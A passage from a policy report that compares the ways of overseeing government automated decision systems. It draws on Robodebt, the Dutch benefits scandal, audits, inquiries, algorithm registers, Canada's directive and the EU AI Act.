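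Carney tested these reforms by imagining another scheme like Robodebt operating under them. He concluded that individuals who complain are now fairly well protected, but that the reforms do much less about harm to large numbers of people at once. In a lecture, he compared relying on individual reviews to fighting a grasshopper plague with a "child's pop gun" (Carney 2026, *Australian Social Services Scandals*). Carney sat part-time on the old tribunal for nearly forty years and was one of the members who ruled against Robodebt, so he is not a neutral observer, but his figures support the point. At its peak the scheme produced 20,000 debts a week. If one in 2,000 reached the tribunal, its members would see ten cases from each week's debts. Even if they spotted the problem at once, the agency could issue another 260,000 debts in the three months it has to respond.

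The number of appeals may matter less than Carney suggests, because one ruling is enough if the agency applies it to everyone. Even 210 rulings were not enough when the agency didn't do that. The evidence so far is mixed on whether agencies now obey the courts.

In 2024 the old tribunal found that the welfare department had for years wrongly divided people's earnings between payment periods. The department paused debt recovery fairly promptly, and the new tribunal's president made the first formal report of a systemic problem. The council declined to investigate. In 2025 the Federal Court also found the earlier practice unlawful, for different reasons. Parliament then changed the law retrospectively and set up a compensation scheme, at a total cost of A$286 million. In 2026 the High Court dismissed a welfare recipient's final appeal.

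The automated penalties for unemployed people that the government is now bringing back are stronger evidence for Carney. In April 2022 parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel someone's payments, but the software went on cancelling them automatically. The problem did not come to light through the tribunal, and the department took ten months to pause the cancellations after noticing it. Officials cancel payments permanently only about 50 times a quarter, so few people have a final decision to appeal. In one quarter, however, the system suspended payments 194,670 times, and the tribunal cannot review suspensions. Most people get the money later, but someone living on a benefit may be unable to pay rent in the meantime.

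Carney's hardest question is what would happen if a harmful scheme were legal. In late 2014 and early 2015, government lawyers and officials warned that income averaging might require a change in the law. If ministers had got the law changed, the debts would have been just as wrong, but Amato would have had no case and the tribunal would have had to apply the new rule. Carney doubts that such a scheme would have ended under the old arrangements without a change of government, so its victims would have had to depend on an election.

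Requiring a law still makes a harmful system easier to resist. A minister has to introduce the bill in public, the opposition can demand to know how the software works, and voters can see which politicians supported the bill. The Dutch government needed four years to get its successor to SyRI through parliament.

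## What auditors, ombudsmen and public inquiries can do

Amato's case helped to end Robodebt because the scheme was unlawful and she was willing to sue. Auditors and ombudsmen can investigate even when nobody sues, criticise a system that is legal but unfair, and ask an agency for papers that no claimant has seen. But they can usually only recommend changes, so an agency that disagrees can keep its system as it is.

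### Inspections and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, looking for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it relies on complaints from citizens and interest groups. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer fire-alarm oversight. Members on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that have upset nobody, while a member who responds to a complaint earns credit from the person who made it. The people who complain also do much of the work of finding the problem.

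The argument for relying on complaints is weakest for software that few people notice. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that even disadvantaged groups often had someone to speak for them, but people wrongly flagged by a fraud model may not know that they belong to a group. Such software therefore needs routine inspection, which does not depend on complaints.

An auditor can find common errors by comparing a small random sample of decisions with payslips or other original records. If one decision in ten is wrong, checking 20 gives an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one error, and checking 50 gives a 99.5 per cent chance. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the auditor needs to check about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. By contrast, only one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. Detecting discrimination takes larger samples, because the auditor has to compare how the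 system treats different groups.

Alarms can still help inspectors decide where to look first. But Healy and Malhotra found that voters seldom reward prevention, which gives politicians little reason to pay for inspections.

### Dutch audits and fines

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the government spends its money, drew up a list of basic requirements for algorithms in 2021. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it applied the list to nine systems that affected citizens or businesses. The auditors asked who was responsible for each system, how good the model and data were, and whether the agency had dealt with privacy, IT security and ethics. Three of the nine met all the requirements.

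Three agencies fell short in several ways. The police had not checked for bias in the Crime Anticipation System, which they used to predict where and when crimes were likely. The national office for identity data and the justice ministry's migration department had outsourced their algorithms without settling who was responsible for what. The identity office could not check for itself whether its software judged passport photographs correctly.

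Auditors could examine the police software without waiting for a victim to discover it, which is their main advantage over the courts. But they mostly tested whether agencies had safeguards, and an agency with good safeguards can still apply an unlawful rule. Such an audit would probably have caught the tax authority's biased risk model more easily than Robodebt's income averaging.

Auditors also can't look at everything. In 2024 the Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, and only about 5 per cent appeared in the public algorithm register that the government opened in December 2022. At nine systems a year, auditing all 433 would take 48 years, so auditors have to choose which ones to examine. The incomplete register makes it harder for anyone else to check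 the rest.

The Dutch data-protection authority can fine government bodies as well as report on them. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using the nationality of childcare benefit applicants in an unlawful and discriminatory way. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for keeping a blacklist of suspected fraudsters for years without a proper legal basis. The second fine came to about €14 for each of the roughly 270,000 names on the list.

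A fine on a government agency is an odd punishment, because one part of the state pays another and taxpayers bear the cost. The fines also came late, after the cabinet had resigned and voters had re-elected the governing parties. Their main value was to put on record, with legal force, that the tax authority had discriminated.

### How an investigation came to protect Robodebt

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation into the Robodebt scheme on 10 January 2017 because so many people had complained, according to the office's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). The departments of human services, which ran the scheme, and social services, which was responsible for the law behind it, had to answer the Ombudsman's questions.

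The social services department's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with that law. On 16 January, the day officials first met the investigators, a manager asked one of those lawyers' colleagues in the department, Anne Pulford, about averaging as a "last resort". Pulford later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she vaguely remembered talk of needing to find a legal basis for it. Eight days later she advised, in general terms and without details of the data, that averaging was lawful, which seemed to conflict with the 2014 advice.

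The human services department was working on the investigators' draft. One official told colleagues that they had a great opportunity to "effectively co-write the report", because investigators who were short of time would copy and paste the department's wording. Another wrote that the aim was to remove problem areas, particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness.

On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked social services for any legal advice it had received about averaging, past or present. Pulford and her manager both thought the request covered the 2014 advice. A draft reply on the morning of 23 February included it. The reply sent that afternoon contained only the 2017 advice. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, had approved it with the words "Thanks – fine to go".

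The investigators noticed the gap from a 2015 brief to ministers, which mentioned that social services thought the law would have to change. The next day they asked for that advice. On 1 March the department sent the 2014 advice and said that it concerned an earlier version of the scheme, and that human services had since changed the process to address the concerns in it. The anti-corruption commission found that Wilson knew this explanation was misleading.

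The Ombudsman's staff still had doubts about the scheme and raised the question of its legality in a draft. The final version left this out, according to The New Daily (2023), and the government then used the report to defend the scheme. The human services department, which had paused the system in January to make improvements, restarted it and went on averaging incomes for another two and a half years. The Canberra Times reported that the royal commission later concluded the investigation "did more harm than good", because it helped the scheme's supporters deflect criticism from advocacy groups, the press and the opposition.

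### What stronger powers and technical staff would have changed

According to Fellows's briefing for members of parliament, *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024*, the Ombudsman already had the power in 2017 to issue a formal notice for documents, which it is a crime to ignore. The office instead relied on a kind of request that carries no penalty for refusal.

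By 1 March the investigators had the 2014 advice, but only the department's word for why it no longer applied. A formal notice might have produced the instructions on which the advice was based. These described a scheme much like the one in operation, so they would have shown that the department's explanation was false. Even without them, an independent lawyer could have told the investigators whether to believe the explanation. The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, told the royal commission that he should have referred the department to the tribunal because of his doubts. He could also have left those doubts in the published report, which would have required no new power.

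Since 15 February 2025, the Ombudsman has had new powers based on two of the royal commission's recommendations, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. Officials have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the office, which can also access an agency's records remotely. Fellows expects most investigations to run as before, with the new powers reserved for agencies that act in bad faith.

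Technical staff would have helped in 2017 mainly by asking whether the debts matched what people had actually earned. The investigators examined the scheme's business rules and were satisfied that its debts were accurate on the information the department had. A statistician would more likely have picked 50 people with averaged debts and checked those debts against their payslips.

Someone used to working with data might also have doubted that averaging was a last resort. The 2015 brief, which the investigators had from 20 January, linked averaging to about 867,000 planned checks. According to Information Age, the department planned to make them over three years, or 289,000 a year, but had staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. If staff could properly examine no more than about one case in ten, software would have to settle most of the rest, and it had little but averages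 to use when people did not send in their payslips. An investigator could see this without programming skills, but would find it much harder to examine a machine-learning model that ranks people for investigation without them.

The Ombudsman's recent work on unemployment benefits has been tougher. In August 2025 the office found that the government had unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024, The Point reports. A later report found that the department's attempt to fix this was not fair and reasonable. The government is nevertheless bringing back automated penalties. Better investigations can expose harm more reliably, but ministers still decide how to respond.

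### Two inquiries compared

The Dutch and Australian governments each faced a full public inquiry after the ordinary watchdogs had failed. The inquiries differed in who set them up and when they reported.

| | Dutch parliamentary committee | Robodebt Royal Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | The lower house, with the same government in office | A new government, three months after winning an election |
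| Who led it | Members of parliament from several parties | Catherine Holmes, a retired chief justice |
| Duration | July to December 2020 | August 2022 to July 2023 |
| Evidence | About 20 witnesses, in two weeks of hearings | 115 witnesses, in 303 hours of hearings |
| Recommendations | A general call to prevent a repeat | 57 |
| First consequence | The cabinet resigned within a month | Officials and a former prime minister faced further investigation |

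Both inquiries could make witnesses testify under oath. The royal commission examined the files in much more depth, issuing 180 notices to produce documents and 200 to give information, according to its website. The Australian government set aside A$30 million for it. The Dutch committee must have cost far less, since its members were already paid by parliament and heard evidence for only two weeks.

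The Dutch committee found that ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself had all violated basic principles of the rule of law, which was unusually frank for a group of MPs. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, she was also struck by how little interest anyone had shown in whether the scheme was legal, and by how far officials would go to oblige ministers who wanted savings. She found that welfare fraud was minuscule, contrary to what ministers had implied over the years. None of the four bodies that might have hindered the scheme, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, had done so.

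The Dutch committee worked faster than the Australian commission but investigated in less depth. It reported three months before an election, so voters had its findings when they voted, even if few acted on them. The Australian commission, with eleven months and almost a million documents, could establish who had known what, but it reported 14 months after the government responsible had lost office. The Dutch parliament later decided that it needed a longer inquiry too. A second committee, with the full powers of a parliamentary inquiry, reported in February 2024 that the state had been blind to people and the law, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

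### What governments did with the recommendations

The Australian government accepted 56 of the robodebt inquiry's 57 recommendations, some only in principle, and set aside A$22 million over four years for them, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). It rejected the proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. Robodebt had reached cabinet in such documents, and the change would have opened the governing Labor party's papers as well as the Coalition's.

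By February 2026 the government had carried out all the recommendations on dealing with the Ombudsman, most of those on government lawyers, and those on budget proposals that the anti-corruption commission had asked about. The commission thought these changes were enough to prevent a repeat of the misconduct. Holmes had wanted departments to attach their legal advice to any budget proposal that might need a change in the law. According to the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), ministers preferred "clear, concise and succinct summaries", and the government marked the recommendation as implemented. This reform is weaker than it sounds, because a summary misled cabinet in 2015 by wrongly stating that the scheme would not change how officials assessed income.

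Progress was slowest on the two recommendations about software. Holmes asked the government to consider a consistent law on automated decisions, with published rules and algorithms, and a body to monitor and audit those decisions. In November 2024 the government listed both as "ongoing", and it has since proposed a law. A government can change its internal procedures much more easily than it can accept an outsider with the power to inspect its systems, but routine inspection would best catch the next faulty system.

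The Dutch committee left no such list, so its effect is harder to measure. Its finding of injustice made it politically impossible to refuse compensation, but payment has been slow. In early 2025 Chris van Dam, who had led the committee, was advising the government on how to speed up the process.

### Findings of corruption and no prosecutions

Holmes used a sealed chapter to name the people she thought others should investigate. She referred six of them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had opened that month. The six were Morrison and five senior officials, including Wilson.

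In April 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided not to investigate. After hundreds of complaints, the inspector who oversees the commission found that its head, who knew one of the six, had mishandled this conflict of interest. A retired High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the decision and recommended an investigation, which a deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, began in April 2025. She heard 39 witnesses in private, and the commission published the results in March 2026.

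Kilgour found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four. One was Wilson, for misleading the Ombudsman. The other was Mark Withnell, a manager at human services, who assured social services in 2015 that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, although he intended averaging to be central to it.

Kilgour referred nobody for prosecution, and she explains why in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). The commission can force witnesses to give answers that incriminate them, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them. Withnell told Kilgour that he had always known the proposal involved averaging, and that he had written the changes that made it look otherwise. Without that evidence, she thought, a jury could reasonably doubt what he had known. Prosecutors could use what Wilson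 had told the royal commission, but she made her most damaging admissions later, to Kilgour.

Compelling people to talk therefore helped expose misconduct but made it harder to punish. By then both officials had retired, so the department could not dismiss them either. In 2024, the public service's own investigation of 16 officials found that 12 had broken its code of conduct. The few still employed faced penalties such as fines and demotion.

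### Two readings of Morrison's clearance

Holmes concluded that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled. In February 2015 he signed a brief which mentioned that averaging would need a change in the law, but the proposal he took to cabinet a month later did not mention this. She thought he should have asked why.

Kilgour thought a busy minister could easily have missed the contradiction. Departments often changed their minds while developing a proposal, and ministers treated the final version as a guarantee that the departments had settled their differences. This proposal was one of 51 from the same portfolio, and a cabinet committee considered them mainly through finance department summaries during weeks of long meetings. Every official who gave evidence on the point also denied that Morrison had told them he wanted to avoid legislation.

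Kilgour also argued that if Morrison had suspected deception, he would have spoken up, because he would have foreseen that others would soon discover it and that the government would suffer for it. Australian experience gives this little support. The government won the next two elections after the 2014 advice, which became public only at the royal commission, more than seven years later. She offered the argument only "for the sake of completeness", so her conclusion does not depend on it, but it shows that even an investigator can easily overestimate how much governments fear voters.

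Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the result as a rejection of Holmes's main findings and of a "false political narrative" promoted by Labor. He argued that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, and expressed sympathy for those the scheme had harmed. Kilgour did clear him of dishonesty and did not accept that he should have spotted the problem, but he went further than she did on one point. Holmes had found untrue his evidence that officials told him averaging was a long-standing practice. Morrison says the investigation proved that his evidence was not untrue. Kilgour accepted that human services had long used averaging as a last resort, but she thought it unnecessary to decide whether anyone had told him so.

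Critics read the same report as proof that ministers can escape responsibility. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that a careful minister can always say "I was not advised" and blame officials. The Greens complained that the scheme's architects had "walked away scot-free", according to The Point. In Pearls and Irritations' *Freedom at last for the Robodebt Six, thanks to the NACC*, a commentator now accepted that much of the affair was a blunder rather than a provable conspiracy. But he called some of Kilgour's reasoning specious and objected that, because the hearings were private, nobody could judge how hard she had questioned the witnesses. Felicity de Somerville, whose bank account the government had emptied of A$11,500 in 2017, told the news agency AAP that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising",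 as Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reported.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kilgour had to decide whether Morrison was dishonest, and serious maladministration is not corruption under the law she applied. She accepted that a minister can be responsible for a department's failings without being personally at fault. Parliament and voters are supposed to enforce that responsibility, but Morrison had left parliament two years before Kilgour reported.

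### How far the watchdogs depend on elections

Australian governments decide whether to hold a royal commission and what it may examine, so this one could hardly have happened without a change of government. But an inquiry can also take place under the government it investigates, as the Dutch committee's did. By 2020 the Dutch governing parties held only half the seats in the lower house, and some of their own MPs, especially Omtzigt, wanted to find out what had happened.

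The Australian Senate, where the government also lacked a majority, held inquiries into Robodebt before 2022. But ministers refused to give it their legal advice, and the Coalition government dismissed its criticism. A parliament can substitute for a change of government only if it can obtain documents and the government needs its support.

Permanent bodies depend less on who won the last election. Members of the Dutch Court of Audit hold their posts until retirement, and Australia's auditor-general serves a single ten-year term. Glenn, by contrast, was only acting Ombudsman when he had to decide whether to challenge a scheme that ministers were defending on television. Nobody has shown that his temporary status affected his judgement, but it put him in a weak position to challenge the government.

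Governments and parliaments also decide how much these bodies can spend and what they may do in public. Kilgour held private hearings because the law allows public ones only in exceptional circumstances, a restriction that Labor passed in 2022 with the Coalition's support. Both parties expected to govern again, so both had reason to limit public hearings. Pressure outside elections can still work, as it did when complaints forced the commission to reopen the Robodebt cases, but those complaints came from people who already knew the scandal well, and people won't complain about a system they have never heard of.

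## Which rules can act before a system is used

Every court, tribunal and inquiry that dealt with Robodebt did so after the government had demanded the money. A test before launch would have cost much less. Officials could have run the averaging formula on a few hundred files they had already reviewed by hand and compared the debts it calculated with the actual debts.

The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save about A$85 million a quarter. Even if three months of testing had lost a whole quarter's savings, the testing would have been worthwhile if it had more than about a 1 in 28 chance of preventing the scheme, which went on to cost A$2.4 billion. Voters seldom reward that kind of caution, but a rule can make an agency check its software even when voters are not interested.

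Governments have tried several such rules. They differ most in whether an agency has to wait for anything before it switches the system on.

| Rule | What must happen | If it does not | Must the agency wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | The agency publishes a description | Usually nothing | No |
| Canada's directive | The department scores the system, publishes the result and meets the requirements for that score | Sanctions inside government | Yes, and riskier systems need approval |
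| Article 27 of the EU's AI Act | The public body assesses the effects on people's rights and notifies a regulator | Penalties that each country sets | Until it has done the assessment, but not for approval |
| US city ordinances | The council votes on police surveillance technology | In some cities, residents can sue | Yes |
| Authorising law | Parliament permits software to decide | Courts may overturn the decisions | Yes |

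### Registers of systems in use

A register is a public list of the algorithms that agencies use, usually with a short description of each. It can alert a reporter or a charity to a system before any victim complains.

Since 2024 the British government has required central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that meets its criteria. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets them withhold details that could harm policing, damage a supplier's business or help people game the system. The requirement is government policy, not law, and carries no fine. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records by May 2025. The later *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives 125, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*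 contains 136, from 73 public bodies.

Departments met their target of publishing, by the end of 2025, every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. But the target left out the public bodies attached to departments, and the government only encourages the rest of the public sector, such as councils, to take part. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a department identified all its tools.

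The Dutch register is much larger. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Amsterdam had published 69 of them, while Maastricht had joined without publishing anything and Gouda had not joined. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data-protection authority that had fined the tax office, reported in *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025) that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5 per cent of the registered algorithms had a fundamental-rights assessment.

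The Dutch data protection authority's *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) says the national algorithm register contains only a selection of what agencies use because there is hardly any legal duty to register. The cabinet had already conceded that progress was insufficient in its *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op Rapportage AI- en Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025). According to a Dutch government letter to parliament, the economics ministry aimed to publish all its high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, but only "at least one" other algorithm with a serious impact.

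The US federal inventory began with a 2020 order by Donald Trump. Agencies list their uses of AI each year and mark those that are "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences for people. For 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, 445 of them high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Brookings calculates that the total rose 69 per cent in a year. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a rise of 105 per cent, because it starts from a lower figure for 2024.

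The inventory has known gaps. It omits any AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, used in other agencies. The Justice Department says its list is incomplete because the law restricts what it can share, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The White House budget office did not publish its instructions to agencies for 2025, although it had in earlier years, according to FedScoop. This made it harder for outsiders to judge what the list should include.

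Small changes in wording also moved systems out of the strictest category. In 2024 agencies had to flag any AI that would "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. The 2025 wording applies only to AI whose output is the principal basis for a decision, so it might exclude a score that a caseworker reads alongside a file, even if the score significantly influences the decision. Of the 207 uses flagged in 2024 that Brookings could match, agencies had downgraded 32, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department.

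More than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about testing, impact assessments, monitoring or appeals. The budget office had told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that still did not meet the requirements by April 2026, unless a senior official granted a waiver, so some agencies may have filled these gaps since.

The main problem with a register is that a truthful entry can hide the fault. An entry for Robodebt could have stated accurately that the software compared declared income with tax records, without mentioning that it divided a year's pay by 26. A register also works only if someone reads it, but that is a smaller problem, since at an hour per entry one person could read the whole Dutch register in about eight months.

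Governments may not be writing AI registers for lawyers. Canada published a register of more than 400 AI systems in November 2025. The government expected it to reduce duplication and help departments find ways to work more efficiently (Tessono and Guha, 2026). An official looking for software to reuse needs less detail about a system than a lawyer checking whether its formula is lawful.

### Canada's questionnaire

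The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires a federal department to assess a system and publish the result before putting it into operation. The directive covers software that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It would therefore cover systems that apply fixed rules, like Robodebt, as well as machine learning.

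Officials answer about a hundred questions. Some are about risks, such as how long a decision's effects last, and others are about safeguards. Each answer earns points. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the system's impact level. If the safeguard answers earn at least 80 per cent of their own maximum, the department takes 15 per cent off the risk score.

| Level | Risk score | Effect on people | Main requirements |
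|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Slight and brief | A general explanation of results |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | Review by an outside expert and notice to those affected |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | As for II, plus a human makes the final decision and the head of the department approves the system |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | As for III, but with more review and approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

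Suppose a debt-recovery program scores 55 per cent. That puts it at level III, so an official has to make every final decision. If the department can show enough safeguards, the score falls to about 47 per cent, which is level II, and the software can issue debts alone. A department that wants to save on staff therefore has a strong reason to do well on the safeguard questions, whether by introducing real safeguards or only describing them.

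The department answers the questions itself, and no outside regulator can fine it or halt the system for answering badly. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes how the Treasury Board's staff have repeatedly revised the questions and the scoring. Revisions can close loopholes, but the department still fills in the form. The same conflict of interest exists elsewhere. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, warned that agencies gain by classifying a system as minimal risk because they escape some requirements.

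The outside review is probably the most valuable part of the directive. It applies from level II upwards, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The directive also tells departments to consult their lawyers early, but that alone would not have stopped Robodebt, because officials received a lawyer's warning in 2014 and went ahead anyway. An outside welfare specialist such as Whiteford, who recognised the flaw in 2017, would have been harder for officials to manage.

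Software that passes an assessment can still fail later. In 2022 a faulty update caused ArriveCAN, an app for people entering Canada, to send about 10,000 travellers incorrect instructions to quarantine. The directive requires a new assessment when a system's function changes, but a department may not consider a routine update a change of function.

### The rights assessment in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require something similar from public bodies in all member countries. Before first using a high-risk AI system, a public body must describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It must then send the results to the national regulator. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, does not require the body to wait for a reply, and in similar cases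 the body may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the supplier.

Article 27 requires a description of the risks but sets no standard that the system must meet. A benefits agency could comply by writing that its fraud model may wrongly accuse immigrants and that staff will review every case. Other parts of the act set standards for accuracy and data, but mostly for the companies that supply the systems. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined for breaking the act.

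The rules for high-risk systems used in areas such as welfare, policing and migration do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that the EU published in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Systems already on the market before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although the original act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

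Article 27 of the AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because the act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens makes the same point about simple programs that award or recover benefits. A government could therefore comply with the act and still automate a bad formula.

### Council votes on police technology

In more than 20 American cities and counties, the police need the elected council's approval before they buy or use surveillance technology. The police typically publish a report on the tool's likely effects and a policy for using it, then the council holds a public hearing and votes. This process makes particular politicians responsible for a particular system, which elections rarely do.

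Councils have used such votes to limit or ban surveillance technology. In 2014, after protests, Oakland's council limited a planned citywide surveillance centre to the port. That dispute was over the budget, and the city wrote its approval rule afterwards. San Francisco's supervisors banned the police from using face recognition when they adopted their approval rule in 2019.

A California law has a similar requirement for military equipment. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let the police kill people with remote-controlled robots in extreme emergencies. Protests and national news coverage followed, and the supervisors reversed the decision a week later, before the police had used a robot in this way. If a police chief could have adopted the policy privately, there would have been no such pressure before the first death.

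But councils often approve police requests. In 2023 San Diego's council accepted street-light cameras and licence-plate readers that the city's privacy board had voted against. It is hard to measure how often councils refuse, because the police can withdraw a request they expect to lose or ask for less in the first place, and neither is recorded as a refusal. Councillors also answer to voters who worry about crime. In 2024 San Francisco's voters loosened their city's approval rule by passing Proposition E.

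The police sometimes avoid the council's vote by using private cameras, over which the council may have little control. During protests in 2020, San Francisco officers watched the crowds through a network of several hundred private cameras without approval from the Board of Supervisors. Protesters sued, as the ordinance allowed, but in 2022 a judge ruled for the city because the police had briefly used the same cameras in 2019. In New Orleans, reporters revealed in 2025 that the police had received live face-recognition alerts from a private camera network for about two years, despite an ordinance restricting the technology.

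### Australian laws that let computers decide

A national parliament could perform the same check by deciding which official decisions software may make. Australia's parliament has had many chances to do this. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, found 35 pieces of federal legislation that let a computer decide on an official's behalf. A typical clause lets a department head use a program for any decision the head could make under that law, and treats the program's decision as the head's own. The same clause covers both calculating a payment and judging whether someone deserves one.

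Jobberns and Guihot searched the ministers' explanations and the parliamentary debates for discussion of these clauses, and scored what they found from 1 (none) to 3 (some substance). Most clauses passed with little or no debate, under both Labor and Coalition governments. Thirteen arrived in omnibus bills, which bundle many unrelated changes into one vote. The social security clause came in a 2001 bill on debt recovery. Neither house debated it, and it was in force when Robodebt began 14 years later.

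In 2012 the government added such clauses to two child support laws, at the end of a budget bill. An opposition senator, Mitch Fifield, admitted "a gap in my knowledge" about what they involved and suggested he might ask the minister at a later hearing. Jobberns and Guihot found no record that the subject came up there.

In March 2017 members properly debated one such bill, which would have let computers decide claims by military veterans. Newspapers had been reporting false Robodebts for two months, and Amanda Rishworth, then in opposition, raised the welfare agency's problems. The government accepted limits that stopped a program from rejecting a veteran's claim or deciding whether military service had contributed to an injury. Of the 35 laws, only the three amended by that bill have any such limits.

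Members of parliament seem to behave much like voters, ignoring a technical clause until a scandal shows them what it could do. The study doesn't quite prove this, because Jobberns and Guihot did not search the work of all the parliamentary committees. Members may also have seen the clauses as harmless confirmation of what departments were already doing, though if so, they did not ask what that was.

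Requiring a law before a system is used therefore protects people mainly when someone in parliament already has a reason to worry. The Dutch bill that followed SyRI took four years to pass because campaigners and a court had given members that reason, whereas a clause in an omnibus bill can pass without anyone having to defend it.

The public also learns little from the laws about what happens once a system is in use. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, Mondaq reports. In the information they must publish about their work, four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. From 10 December 2026, an agency's privacy policy must also tell people if it uses software to make important decisions about them,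 or to do much of the work behind such decisions.

### Whether the rules stop anything

One objection to all these rules is that agencies will treat them as forms to fill in, and much of the evidence supports it. The gaps in the Dutch register and the American inventory show that agencies have failed even to complete the forms. Counting the systems that agencies have abandoned does little to answer this objection. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that Dutch organisations had ended 141 of their 433 AI systems, but the organisations thought 82 of the 141 had worked as well as expected or better. They had dropped some because they lacked the capacity to develop them further.

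The same audit shows why a test is harder to fake than a description. Organisations did not know whether 35 per cent of the systems they used met expectations, in some cases because they had never set any goals. An agency can describe a system without knowing whether it works, but it has to decide what counts as working before it can pass a test.

Before deciding whether to launch it fully, Amsterdam tested a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers corrected this, and in 2023 the city tried the model on new applications. In that trial it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was no better than the caseworkers it was meant to help. The city abandoned it that year. The trial affected real applicants, but far fewer than a full launch would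 have, and nobody had to go to court to stop the model.

Amsterdam chose to run this test. Its politicians had seen the childcare benefits affair ruin thousands of families and knew how much a biased fraud model could hurt them. The limits in the veterans' bill and the reversal over police robots also came when the subject was in the news. Rules that apply before use still partly face the problem of low salience, but they reduce the number of people who have to care from enough voters to swing an election to a few officials or a majority of an 11-member board.

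A rule that blocks a system's use until it passes a test could work without a recent scandal, but only if the agency does not control the test. Robodebt's officials would have been unlikely to fail their own scheme. The software did the division correctly, and they might well have tested only that.

Blocking rules may also prevent more harm than the known cases suggest. A department that expects an outside reviewer to examine a formula may never propose it, and nobody hears about the system that was not built. For the same reason, it is hard to judge whether fear of elections restrains ministers. But a minister can only guess how voters will react to a failure years later, while an official who needs a reviewer's report or a council's vote knows that the system cannot start without it.

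## How to choose an arrangement for a new system

Australia's health department began using software to set older people's home-care funding in November 2025, and no law required an outsider to approve it first. The government plans to use similar software for disability support from April 2027. Labor, which set up the royal commission into Robodebt, introduced both. The home-care system has run long enough to show which checks respond to a problem, and there is still time to choose the checks for the disability system.

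### What the two systems decide

The Support at Home program pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and physiotherapy for older people living in their own homes. An assessor visits the applicant and records their health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, and another determines how urgent the case is. The department insists that the tool follows fixed rules and is not AI, according to HelloCare (2025).

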